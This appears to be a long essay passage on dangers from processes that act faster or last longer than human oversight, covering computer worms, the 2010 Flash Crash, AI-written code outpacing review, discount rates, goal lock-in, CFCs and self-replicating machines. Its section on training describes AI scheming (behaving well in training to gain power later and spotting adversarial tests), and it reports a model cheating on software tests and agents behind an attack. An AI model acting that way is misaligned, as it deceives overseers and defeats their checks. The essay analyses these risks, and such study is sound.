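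Laws can make the buyer care about harm to others. An agent that breaks the law when it pays to do so will stop if the fine, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is greater than the gain. If a crime brings in $1 million and investigators detect one in ten, the fine must exceed $10 million to make the crime unprofitable, or $100 million if better concealment reduces detection to one in a hundred. Good investigators may therefore matter as much as heavy penalties. A law that binds every competitor also lets a scrupulous company follow its conscience without losing business to the others. Hendrycks accepts that very broad cooperation, national and international, could prevent the competition his argument relies on. Canada's experience with cod suggests that legal authority is not enough, since the government gained it over the fishery but did not use it well.

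Selection may also be too weak to remove a slight concern for people. If sparing people reduces an AI's growth by only a billionth in each round, rivals without that concern that started at 1% of the population would need about 4.6 billion rounds to reach half of it. At one round an hour, that is more than 500,000 years. Chance would matter more than selection long before then. Biologists generally expect chance to outweigh an advantage much smaller than one divided by the population size, so among a thousand competing AIs a difference of one in a billion would have no noticeable effect.

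Concern for people is unlikely to be such a small disadvantage at the beginning. While people still occupy most of the land and use most of the energy, an AI that respects their claims gives up a large share of what it could have, and a company that keeps human staff out of loyalty may pay several per cent more than its rivals. The pressure to abandon concern for people would therefore be greatest when they had the most to lose. A patient system might avoid this disadvantage by competing as hard as the others and acting on its concern only after it had won. Selection would then not favour systems that lacked the concern, but people would benefit only if they had survived the competition.

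## Processes that run faster than people can respond

The town council could have stopped its road-building manager in time by meeting daily, but if she had been able to close every clinic in an afternoon, even daily meetings would have been too infrequent. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the American mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that people were building machines that would likewise act too fast for them to intervene in time.

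### Control as feedback

Wiener argued that people might eventually understand any machine, but perhaps not until long after it had finished its task. Many of his contemporaries had assumed that people could always interrupt a machine they had made. He described human action as feedback, in which people act, observe the result and adjust. A patient with locomotor ataxia can have healthy muscles and still be unable to stand, because the body no longer senses the position of its limbs. Similarly, the operators of a fast machine may have a working off switch but not know "until too late" when to use it.

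Wiener's example was a bottle factory run for maximum productivity. A stock of bottles he cannot sell may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The machinery does not have to be intelligent for this to happen, and he could have switched it off on any day. His loss is roughly the daily surplus of bottles multiplied by the number of days before he finds out.

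Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine in time, they had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. This links the argument from timescale mismatch to the argument from optimisation pressure. "Maximum productivity" is a proxy for profit, and an owner who checks his sales only twice a year needs a much better proxy than an owner who checks every morning.

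Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, replied in *Science* a few months later. Wiener had pointed out that Samuel's draughts program could beat Samuel himself after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. In a passage reproduced by Today in Science History, Samuel wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that its apparent intentions are those of its programmer. That is a fair answer to the fear that machines will develop desires of their own, but it does not affect the argument about time, because the bottle factory's owner goes bankrupt even though the factory does exactly what he intended.

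### How far a process grows before anyone acts

Bottles pile up at a steady rate, but some processes feed their own growth. If a process doubles in every period T, and people take a time D to notice it, understand it and act, then before they act it grows by a factor of

2^(D/T)

Halving the response time therefore cuts growth by much more than half. Shortening the response time from twenty doubling times to ten, for example, reduces growth from about a millionfold to about a thousandfold. The formula applies if the doubling time stays constant and the response stops all growth at once.

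Two computer worms show how much the ratio matters. Code Red spread among web servers in July 2001, and Slammer spread among database servers in January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that Slammer at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, and Code Red about every 37 minutes. The first two rows of the table give the paper's figures, and the other rows are calculated by assuming steady doubling from a single machine.

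| | Slammer | Code Red |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 8.5 seconds | 37 minutes |
| Machines infected | about 75,000 | about 359,000 |
| Doublings needed | 16.2 | 18.5 |
| Time needed | 2.3 minutes | 11.4 hours |
| Growth in one minute | 133-fold | 2% |
| Time from 1% of these machines to all of them | 56 seconds | 4.1 hours |

Someone who noticed the Code Red worm when it had reached 1% of its eventual victims would have had about four hours to warn the rest, compared with less than a minute for Slammer. A team that needed an hour to respond would have seen Code Red infections triple. An hour was enough time for Slammer to double more than 400 times, but it would have run out of machines to infect long before then, so the team would have been far too late.

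Real worms run out of machines to infect. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described Code Red with the logistic equation, which epidemiologists also use:

da/dt = K a (1 − a)

Here a is the share of vulnerable machines already infected, and K is the number of new victims each infected machine finds per hour at the start. The factor (1 − a) slows growth later, because more attempts reach machines that are already infected. Staniford and his co-authors found that a K of 1.8 fitted the first outbreak. That implies a doubling time of about 23 minutes, shorter than the 37 minutes Moore and colleagues give, but on either figure the outbreak lasted for hours.

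Code Red was also programmed to stop spreading at midnight, Universal Time. A few machines with inaccurate clocks kept it running, and it began to spread again on 1 August. This time K was only about 0.7, from which Staniford and colleagues infer that people had repaired slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines during the eleven-day break.

### Why Slammer took ten minutes

The Slammer worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, but its early growth suggested it would spread even faster. With an initial doubling time of 8.5 seconds, the logistic equation predicts that it would reach 90% in about 2.7 minutes. That prediction already accounts for the shrinking supply of uninfected machines, so the shortage explains only a small part of the slowdown.

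Slammer's spread was limited mainly by the capacity of the network. The worm was 376 bytes long, so it fitted into a single message, and an infected machine could send copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. Code Red had to open a connection to each machine first, and it spent most of its time waiting. At first, each copy of Slammer sent an average of about 4,000 messages a second. After about three minutes, the total levelled off at just over 55 million a second, because newly infected machines were competing with older ones for the same connections.

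*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that within an hour, many sites were blocking all messages to port 1434, the numbered channel that Slammer used. This relieved the congested networks but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine already had the worm. Restarting a machine removed it, but *Slammer* (Panko, 2003) notes that most machines would have caught it again within minutes unless someone had installed the repair before reconnecting them. The FBI's centre for protecting national infrastructure issued its first advisory after 13 hours.

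Even this late response was relatively easy, because little important traffic used port 1434 and operators could block it with little disruption. If the worm had used the same port as ordinary web pages, blocking that port might have done more harm than the worm did.

Slammer contained no instructions to destroy anything, but the congestion it caused disrupted an emergency call centre near Seattle, put cash machines out of action and led to cancelled flights. It was easy to notice because it never stopped sending copies of itself. If it had stopped after ten minutes, Moore and colleagues think people might have needed hours or days just to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

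People had more than ten minutes to protect themselves, however, because Microsoft had released a repair in July 2002, six months before the outbreak, and had labelled it critical. In that sense, the disaster was partly due to human neglect. But Panko also explains why many administrators had not installed the repair. It required a lot of manual work, earlier repairs had sometimes broken the systems they were meant to protect, and a later one could undo this one if the administrator chose the wrong option. Researchers had reported more than 2,000 security flaws in 2002 alone, and nobody knew which of them a worm would exploit. Administrators therefore had to spread six months of preventive work over thousands of possible attacks, and by the time they knew which flaw to repair, it was too late to do it.

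Future worms could leave people even less time to respond. Five months before Slammer, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver warned that an attacker could list vulnerable machines in advance, which would let a worm skip the slow early stage of its spread. If Slammer had started on 10,000 machines, it would have needed fewer than three doublings to reach 75,000, which would have taken about 25 seconds if the network could have carried the traffic.

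### Markets faster than traders

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell steeply in about five minutes and then recovered most of the loss. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reported on this "Flash Crash" in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). A fund manager had set a program to sell a large number of E-Minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of American shares. The program set its selling speed by the recent volume of trading, without regard to price. Other programs were rapidly trading contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster as the market fell.

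According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. In that time, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold about 80,000 more contracts than they bought, while those who wanted to increase theirs bought only about 50,000. At 2:45:28, the exchange's software automatically stopped trading in E-Minis for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to rise. The fund's program continued selling until 2:51.

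The five-second pause was hardly long enough for a person to work out what was happening in the market, so it probably worked mainly by interrupting the programs' reactions to one another. FIA, a trade body for the futures industry, reports that the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal.

Other price movements end before a person could notice them. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) found 18,520 of them in American share prices between 2006 and 2011. In each, a share price rose or fell at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8% in less than 1.5 seconds. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate. The sizes of the longer events followed a regular statistical pattern called a power law, but the pattern broke down as the researchers included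 events shorter than about a second. They interpreted this as a change from a market shared by people and machines to one in which only machines determine prices.

One explanation for sudden price jumps is that very fast trading programs have to be simple, so many of them use the same few strategies. In a model of this, a trader who looks at the last m price movements can choose from 2^(m+1) effectively different strategies. If 1,000 traders look at the last three movements, there are only 16 strategies, or more than 60 traders for each. Many then buy or sell at once, and the price jumps. If they look at the last twelve movements, there are 8,192 strategies, and large groups seldom form around any one of them. The typical price swing grows in proportion to the number of traders when strategies are crowded, but roughly with the square root of that number when they are not. A hundred times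 as many traders would therefore make swings about a hundred times larger in the first case and about ten times larger in the second.

Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations are possible and that choosing between them may require data on who made each trade. They also found that the ten shares with the most events all belonged to financial institutions, and they compared the events to tiny cracks that can precede a structural failure. But bank shares were unusually unstable during the financial crisis for reasons unrelated to fast trading, so this pattern is weak evidence that the events contributed to the crisis.

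Later data cast doubt on the idea of a separate machine phase. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, applied almost the same definition to 100 heavily traded American shares and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 events, 444 occurred in American Airlines shares on a single day, 28 January, during a short squeeze, when investors who had bet on falling prices had to buy as prices rose. Without that day's events in American Airlines, the 2021 total would still be 1,017, nearly twice the 2014 figure.

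Henrichs and his co-authors think many of the events result from brief shortages of liquidity, when too few orders are waiting for anyone to trade without moving the price. If traders cancel their waiting orders, the next order to buy or sell can make the price jump across the gap they leave. In support of this, the largest jumps tended to occur after little trading, and the difference between buying and selling prices widened before the events began. Most events also happened soon after the main session opened or after it closed, when orders are building up or disappearing. A person can cancel an order or place a large one just as a program can, and the general pattern was similar in 2007 and 2008, when people still did more of the trading. Henrichs and his co-authors do not rule out other causes, and they had no access to the full list of waiting orders.

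If they are right, these events are poor evidence that machines have created a new kind of market. The events are still evidence that markets can move faster than people can respond, because nobody can intervene in a price movement that lasts less than 1.5 seconds, whoever started it. But such a movement usually does limited damage. An investor whose order goes through at the wrong moment loses money, while everyone else may see only a small jump. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that trading algorithms can make trading easier and correct mistaken prices, but can also cause sudden spikes and crashes.

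### When work arrives faster than people can check it

AI can outpace people even if its output doesn't keep growing. Programmers normally submit changes to software as pull requests, which a colleague reads before the changes go into use. Suppose a team can review 100 pull requests a week, and AI raises the number submitted from 100 to 209 a week. After ten weeks, 1,090 are waiting, and the wait for a review has grown from days to almost eleven weeks, although the reviewers work as fast as before.

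The team can avoid the queue by checking less. That is largely what happened at the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) after the company called for twice the output with the help of AI. Pull requests rose to 2.09 times their earlier level. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. If these figures cover the same pull requests, the number that no person reviewed increased about sixfold, although people reviewed more pull requests in total than before.

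This does not seem to have harmed the company so far. Its programmers reverted (undid) changes no more often than before, and the study presents its results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. When people did review AI-written changes, they seem to have been careful. They left about 9% more comments on them than on other changes and took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval. However, programmers revert a change only when someone notices a problem. A security hole might go unnoticed for years, and fewer people now read the code that might contain one. The revert rate is therefore better evidence about obvious faults than about hidden ones.

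AI reviewers might help people keep up, but the evidence is mixed. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who had adopted AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume and pace. That may be partly because the most overloaded teams were the most likely to adopt it. The software company StrongDM has gone further and instructs its agents that people must not review the code at all.

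An AI agent that acts directly, instead of submitting a pull request and waiting for review, can do harm before anyone knows what it has done. OpenAI, for example, took about a week to trace the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to its own agents.

### Brakes that do not wait for people

An automatic trading halt doesn't depend on how fast people can react, because they decide in advance what should trigger it. The exchange's five-second pause in 2010 stopped the fall in E-Minis without anyone having to understand the fall. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee that reviewed the crash agreed the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news. If investors have good reason to sell, a short pause only postpones the fall.

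The pause also applied to only one market. Some individual shares kept falling and briefly traded for as little as a cent, though exchanges later cancelled those trades. Halts can also encourage the selling they are meant to stop, since traders who expect the market to close may hurry to sell first. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after they twice closed the market early amid a rush to sell.

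Another approach is to slow the machines down. In 2016 a new American exchange began sending orders through 38 miles of coiled optical fibre, which delayed them by 350 microseconds. The delay is meant to reduce the advantage that the fastest programs have over others, and is too short for people to intervene. Johnson (2017) warned in *To slow, or not to slow* that nobody knew how such delays would affect the whole network of exchanges, because programs that receive old prices in a batch can wrongly treat them as a burst of new activity.

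Computer networks need automatic defences for the same reason that markets do. Moore and his co-authors saw no conceivable way for human administrators to keep up with a worm like Slammer. Detecting it quickly was feasible. Some of the networks they used for monitoring covered about 65,000 of the internet's roughly 4.3 billion addresses. If the worm had chosen addresses evenly, a single infected machine sending 4,000 messages a second would have reached such a network about every 16 seconds. It is harder to decide, from a few strange messages, whether a worm is spreading and whether blocking it is worth the disruption.

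A defence that acts within seconds has to decide on very little evidence, and it can make mistakes just as quickly. Panko considered a permanently staffed centre that could redirect traffic on the internet's main routers within seconds, but warned that an attacker who impersonated the centre could do far more damage than Slammer. Wiener's advice applies to such a defence as much as to the bottle factory, because people could not correct the defence's mistakes until it had acted. Defences that each cover a small part of the network are safer in this respect, because a mistake in one does less harm, but they may miss an attack that only a wider view would reveal.

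Physical limits can slow a process even if nobody has planned a defence, but they may take effect too late to keep the damage small. The Slammer worm ran short of network capacity only after it had infected thousands of machines, and that shortage was the main cause of the harm.

Engineers can sometimes make a fast process slow enough for people to control. In a nuclear reactor, more than 99% of the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction appear almost immediately. If the reaction could keep going on those alone, its power could multiply many times in a second. The remaining neutrons appear seconds or a minute later, and operators keep the reactor in a state where the reaction cannot continue without these delayed neutrons. Power then changes slowly enough for people and ordinary control equipment to follow. At Chernobyl in 1986, the reactor left that state, and a power surge destroyed it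 within seconds.

AI systems face physical limits too, but these restrict some activities much more than others. A drug that an AI system designs in an hour must still go through months or years of trials in patients, whereas breaking into computers requires only a network connection. Machines that built copies of themselves would have to collect and process materials, so they would probably take far longer to double in number than Slammer did.

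## Goals and effects that outlast human attention

The Slammer worm did its damage before anyone could respond. A process can also go uncorrected because it lasts longer than people keep watching it. It may have goals that extend far into the future, run for a long time, or have effects that persist after it stops.

A system can run for a long time, have lasting effects, or have long-term aims, and each of these can occur without the others. A chess program plans no further than the end of the game, even if someone leaves it running for ten years. A landmine plans nothing, but it can kill a farmer who was born after the war ended. Someone writing a will has aims that reach beyond his own life, though a court may overturn the will within a year. A system's horizon of concern is how far into the future outcomes still affect what it chooses.

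### How much the future counts

Economists describe concern for the future with a discount rate. If someone discounts at a rate r per year, an outcome t years away has a weight of

1 / (1 + r)^t

compared with the same outcome today. Small differences in the rate matter enormously over long periods.

| Years away | Weight at 3% a year | Weight at 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 5% | 90% |
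| 1,000 | 1 part in 7 trillion | 37% |

In reinforcement learning, developers usually set a discount factor, which reduces the weight of a reward for each step it is delayed. With a factor of 0.99, a reward one step later counts for 99% as much, and the weights of all the steps add up to 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. Researchers call this an effective horizon of about 100 steps, although a reward 100 steps away still keeps 37% of its weight. The horizon is ten seconds if each step takes a tenth of a second, and over three months if each step takes a day. The discount factor describes how training scores the system, and the finished system's own aims, if it has any, may extend over a shorter or longer period.

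An agent that discounts the future very little would accept delays that most people would not. If it had a 90% chance of success now and a 99% chance once conditions improved, waiting would be worthwhile as long as it valued the later success at more than 91% of an immediate one. At a discount rate of 3% a year, it would wait up to just over three years. At 0.1%, it would wait up to 95 years, and the people who were suspicious of it at the start would have died by then.

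A patient system would also be readier to accept a month's delay to keep the Earth liveable, as in Christiano's example, so patience alone does not make a system dangerous. A patient system also risks being replaced while it waits. If its operators have a 10% chance of replacing it each year, and only this system would pursue its goal, it would wait no more than about eleven months even at the 0.1% rate. Frequent replacement might therefore push a patient system to act early, while it is still weak enough for people to stop. A system that expected its successors to share its goal would not have this reason to hurry.

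### Whether training would produce distant aims

Training usually scores a system's behaviour over a limited period called an episode, such as one game or one programming task. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes what people would naturally call an episode from the "incentivized episode", the period over which training pressures the system to get good results. Suppose a company trains a chatbot using each user's satisfaction over a month. People would naturally call a single conversation an episode, but the chatbot can also score better by making users return next week, so the incentivized episode lasts a month.

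A within-episode goal concerns only results during the training episode, while a beyond-episode goal also concerns what happens afterwards. A model with a beyond-episode goal might behave well in training to gain power later, which Carlsmith calls scheming. A model with only within-episode goals would gain nothing from power it could use only after the episode. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed systems that are sophisticated enough to scheme.

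One reason to expect beyond-episode goals, which concern what happens after a training episode ends, is that goals do not normally come with a deadline. A model whose goal is working software and a model whose goal is software that works only until the episode ends will write the same code during the episode, so training has no way to favour the second. Companies may also want AIs with long-term goals. A firm that uses an AI to run a warehouse for years will want it to maintain the roof, even if leaks would appear only after the AI's last performance review.

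A model that understands how training works might scheme by scoring well now so that it survives to pursue a long-term goal later. Almost any long-term goal could give it a reason to do this. Training would then do little to remove the goal, and might even strengthen it.

Training penalises a model that gives up reward within an episode for a benefit afterwards. Developers can also test for this behaviour deliberately. For example, they might let a model sacrifice part of its score to leave notes for a later copy of itself, and train it not to do so. Such adversarial training is most likely to work before the model can recognise the test. After that, a model with long-term goals would decline the offer because behaving well during training serves those goals.

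A model may also never learn to consider anything after the episode, because doing so takes effort and earns no reward. This seems quite plausible for short tasks. It is less reassuring for tasks that last months, since even a goal limited to the episode would then extend months ahead.

### What language models choose

Psychologists measure people's patience by asking whether they would prefer a small sum now or a larger one later. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a standard set of 27 such questions. Researchers usually fit the answers with a curve that values a sum A arriving after D days at A/(1 + kD) today, so a smaller k means more patience. The models' values of k were between an eighth and a third of the human figure of about 0.013. At these values, $100 in a hundred days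 is worth about $43 today to a typical person and between $70 and $86 to the models.

The models were less consistent when the researchers set a deadline. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, was asked to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, for a purpose that had to be met within one to five years. Only the smaller sum could arrive in time, but the model chose the larger one about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones chose correctly at least 95% of the time, and the smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

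Rios-Sialer and colleagues also changed Qwen3-4B's preference by adding a particular pattern to its internal activity in one layer. This multiplied the odds of the model favouring the long-term answer over the short-term one by about 3.4. The result suggests that developers might eventually be able to monitor or adjust such preferences directly, though the researchers tested the method on one small model and mainly on financial choices.

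Other experiments also found unstable preferences. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models did not reliably choose the later reward more often as it grew larger and less often as the delay grew. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future.

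None of this is good evidence that today's models have distant aims of their own. The money is imaginary, and a model may choose the later payment because its training data contains a lot of sensible financial advice. An aim that changes when someone rewords the question or reverses the options would not last long. The results do suggest that users can easily give a model a long time horizon, because a model that adopts the outlook in its instructions can be told to plan for the next fifty years.

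### Long tasks and distant aims

AI models can complete increasingly long tasks, but this does not necessarily mean that they care about the more distant future. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of tasks that leading models can complete, called the task time horizon. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, and the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR counted cheating.

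In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a later METR update from November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The hours in these figures are the time a person would need to complete each task. A model might finish a 16-hour task much faster and have no goals for what happens afterwards. Conversely, a person who plants oak trees for his great-grandchildren cares about what happens a century from now, even if he would fail every one of METR's programming tasks.

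Longer task horizons still matter because a system with distant aims must be able to carry out long plans. Developers may also train models on longer tasks as the models improve, which lengthens the training episode. But they cannot easily reward results that take years to appear. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is slow to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. To train a model to plan a decade ahead, developers may have to reward a proxy that they can check much sooner.

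### Conficker after its makers left

A system can keep running for years without having any long-term goals. Conficker, a worm that spread among Windows computers over networks and on USB sticks, appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft had released a patch for a flaw the worm exploited. Each day, infected machines tried to get instructions from a new list of web addresses. Security researchers worked out the lists in advance and took control of many of the addresses, so the machines contacted the researchers' servers instead.

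An executive at the security company Symantec believed that Conficker's makers had abandoned the worm in May 2009, according to the computer security news site Dark Reading (2010). It was still spreading by itself, and 6.5 million machines were infected. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, found it on nearly a million machines six years after researchers had redirected its traffic. Trend Micro, another security company, still ranked it among the most common malicious programs nine years after its discovery.

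If the first two counts are comparable, the number of infections halved about every two years, whereas Slammer's had doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate of decline, going from a million infections to a thousand would take nearly twenty more years. Asghari and colleagues found that national clean-up centres had no visible effect on the decline. Owners had little reason to look for a worm that did not stop their computers working, and internet companies had more urgent threats to deal with.

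This neglect was partly reasonable, since Conficker could do much less harm without instructions. But Dark Reading warned that another group might take control of the infected machines, so they were still at risk after the worm's makers left. The worm also depended on people to supply electricity and keep old computers running, which they did for their own purposes. Conficker gradually lost its hosts as people replaced those computers.

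### CFCs and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) caused lasting harm without having aims or doing anything resembling work. Manufacturers began using them in refrigerators in the 1930s because they were not poisonous or flammable and hardly reacted with other substances. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* explains that they drift through the lower atmosphere for decades. The stability that made them safe in refrigerators also lets them reach the upper stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine repeatedly destroys ozone, which protects living things from much of the same ultraviolet light.

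| Date | Event | Years since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 1930s | CFCs come into use | |
| 1974 | Chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warn that CFCs could destroy ozone | about 40 |
| 1985 | British scientists report severe thinning over Antarctica | 11 |
| 1987 | Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol | 2 |
| About 2000 | Ozone-destroying chemicals over Antarctica peak | 13 |
| About 2066 | Projected recovery over Antarctica | 66 |

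The projection comes from the 2022 scientific assessment, as reported in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. It assumes that current policies continue, and puts the ozone layer's return to its 1980 level at about 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 over the rest of the world. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) puts the ozone hole's recovery slightly later, in the 2070s. Even on the earlier date, recovery after the agreement will take far longer than governments took to reach the agreement after the warning.

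Such a slow recovery is hard to see from one year to the next, and a single bad year can make the treaty seem to have failed. In 2025 the hole was the fifth smallest since 1992. NOAA (2026), the American agency that monitors the oceans and atmosphere, reports that the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years because unusual winds kept the air over Antarctica cold. It would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals were still at their 2000 level.

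The treaty also needs continuing attention because it exempts chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put leaks from this use at about 3.6% of production, compared with 0.5% in their reference case. If leaks continue at the higher rate, they could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years.

Discounting helps explain how people can cause such harm without being hostile or stupid. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, stays in the air for about a hundred years on average, so roughly 1% of it disappears each year. A planner who discounts future harm at 3% a year reduces its weight about three times as fast as the gas disappears. If the gas will do $1 billion of damage in a century, the planner counts that as about $52 million today. Planners can therefore cause long-lasting effects because they give those effects so little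 weight.

### Why correction comes late

The British writer David Collingridge described a more general difficulty, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

CFCs fit the pattern fairly well. In the 1930s, manufacturers could have chosen another refrigerant at little cost, but nobody understood what chlorine would do in the stratosphere. By 1974, CFCs were in refrigerators and spray cans around the world. Collingridge concluded that people should prefer technologies whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct easily, rather than rely on foresight. By that standard CFCs were a bad choice, since the mistake took decades to discover and nobody can remove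 the gas from the air once it is released.

The dilemma is less strict than it sounds, because theory can sometimes provide a warning while change is still practical. Molina and Rowland used chemistry to predict the damage to the ozone layer eleven years before anyone reported the thinning over Antarctica, and the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. But it took the observed damage to bring about a worldwide agreement, and by then the CFCs that would cause much of the future damage were already in the atmosphere.

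### Whether goals could be locked in

Collingridge thought late correction would be difficult. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AI could make it practically impossible. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any mental work that people can. Their argument has three premises:

1. Digital storage can preserve a detailed record of someone's goals without loss.
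2. Advanced AI systems could pursue those goals reliably, and people or other AIs could check them against the record.
3. An institution run by such systems could become powerful enough to defeat rivals, prevent rebellion and survive natural disasters.

If all three hold, the institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Past regimes could not expect this, because rulers die, heirs want different things and soldiers sometimes refuse orders. Finnveden and his co-authors claim that such stability is possible, given enough investment and the support of most of the world's economic and military power. They do not claim it is likely, and the goals it preserved could be good or bad.

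An earlier version of the idea had less support. *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on Cold Takes, a blog about the future of humanity, named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of the blog's own case that this century could shape the very distant future. The post described the blog's earlier account of lock-in as far from thorough and said that it had only some informal notes from Riedel to support it, not an in-depth technical report.

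One objection is that machines wear out. Chips fail, and replacing them requires factories, mines and power stations, which also need maintenance. Keeping copies partly answers this objection. Suppose an institution stores its goals on several machines, each with a 1% chance of corruption every year, and once a year restores them all to the version stored on most of them. The goals would survive for about 3,400 years on average with three copies and more than two billion years with eleven.

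These figures assume that the copies fail independently, which is much harder to ensure than making the copies. A war, or a flaw in software that all eleven share, could corrupt most of them at once. If such a shared failure has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year, the average survival time is at most a thousand years, however many copies there are. A space probe that outlived its makers would face the same problem with no one nearby to repair it.

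Institutions can also drift while their records stay intact. The US Constitution has forbidden "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791, but courts have changed which punishments they count as cruel and unusual. A stored goal would also need interpretation in situations its writers never imagined. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest keeping copies of the original minds and reviving them to settle difficult cases. But a revived mind would have to learn about the new world before it could judge well, and what it learned might change its views. Resetting it after each decision would limit this drift, but it would still be judging a world it barely knew.

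These objections are much stronger against a lock-in of a million years than against one of a century. An institution with a one-in-a-thousand chance of collapse each year has a 90% chance of lasting a century, a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and practically no chance of lasting a million. Even a century-long lock-in would outlast everyone who remembered living under different rules.

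## Self-replicating machines on Earth

An institution that pursued one goal for centuries would have to keep replacing its worn-out machines. If the machines could build their own replacements, they would need less help from people, and if each built more than one, their numbers would grow. Such machines would be replicators, like viruses and computer worms, but they would have to build their copies from physical materials.

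### Von Neumann's constructor

It seems that a machine cannot contain complete plans of itself. The plans would be part of the machine, so they would have to include plans of the plans, and so on for ever. In the late 1940s, John von Neumann solved this problem by having the machine use one description in two ways. His design has four parts:

- a builder, which can make anything from a description of it, using parts it finds nearby
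- a copier, which duplicates a description without following it
- a controller, which operates the builder and then the copier
- a description of the builder, copier and controller, but not of the description itself

The builder follows the description and makes a second builder, copier and controller. The copier then duplicates the description, and the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine, which now has all the parts of the original. Living cells similarly follow the instructions in their DNA to make proteins, and copy the DNA when they divide. Von Neumann worked out this design before biologists knew the structure of DNA.

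Using the description twice also allows changes to pass from one generation to the next. Suppose the description includes a drill that the machine doesn't need for reproduction. If the copier makes a mistake in that part, the offspring will have an ordinary drill and an altered description. Its own offspring will have the altered drill, and so will their descendants. If a drill gets bent, later generations are unaffected, because the machine copies the description, not the drill. A mistake in the description of the builder or copier will usually result in a machine that cannot reproduce. Mistakes elsewhere can accumulate, and if a new drill helps a machine make more copies of itself, selection will spread it.

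The builder needs a supply of suitable parts, and living replicators also depend on their surroundings. A bacterium, for example, relies on other organisms for food. In *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, Szabo suggests that the simplest self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, which grows slowly. He thinks a replicator probably has to give up speed to live on many kinds of material. If so, the most alarming kind of self-replicating machine, one that copies itself very quickly and can consume almost anything, is less plausible.

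### Drexler's bottle

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined replicators smaller than a living cell. In a calculation reproduced in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), he assumed that a replicator contains a billion atoms and places a million of them per second. It would then copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is roughly how long a bacterium takes in good conditions.

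If a replicator and all its descendants each made one copy every 1,000 seconds, there would be 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, of them after ten hours, whereas the first replicator alone would make only 36 copies in that time. The 69 billion would still be hard to see, because together they would weigh little more than a milligram if they consisted mostly of carbon.

| Time | Doublings | Number of replicators | Total mass if made of carbon |
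|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 69 billion | 1.4 milligrams |
| 18 hours | 66 | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 tonnes |
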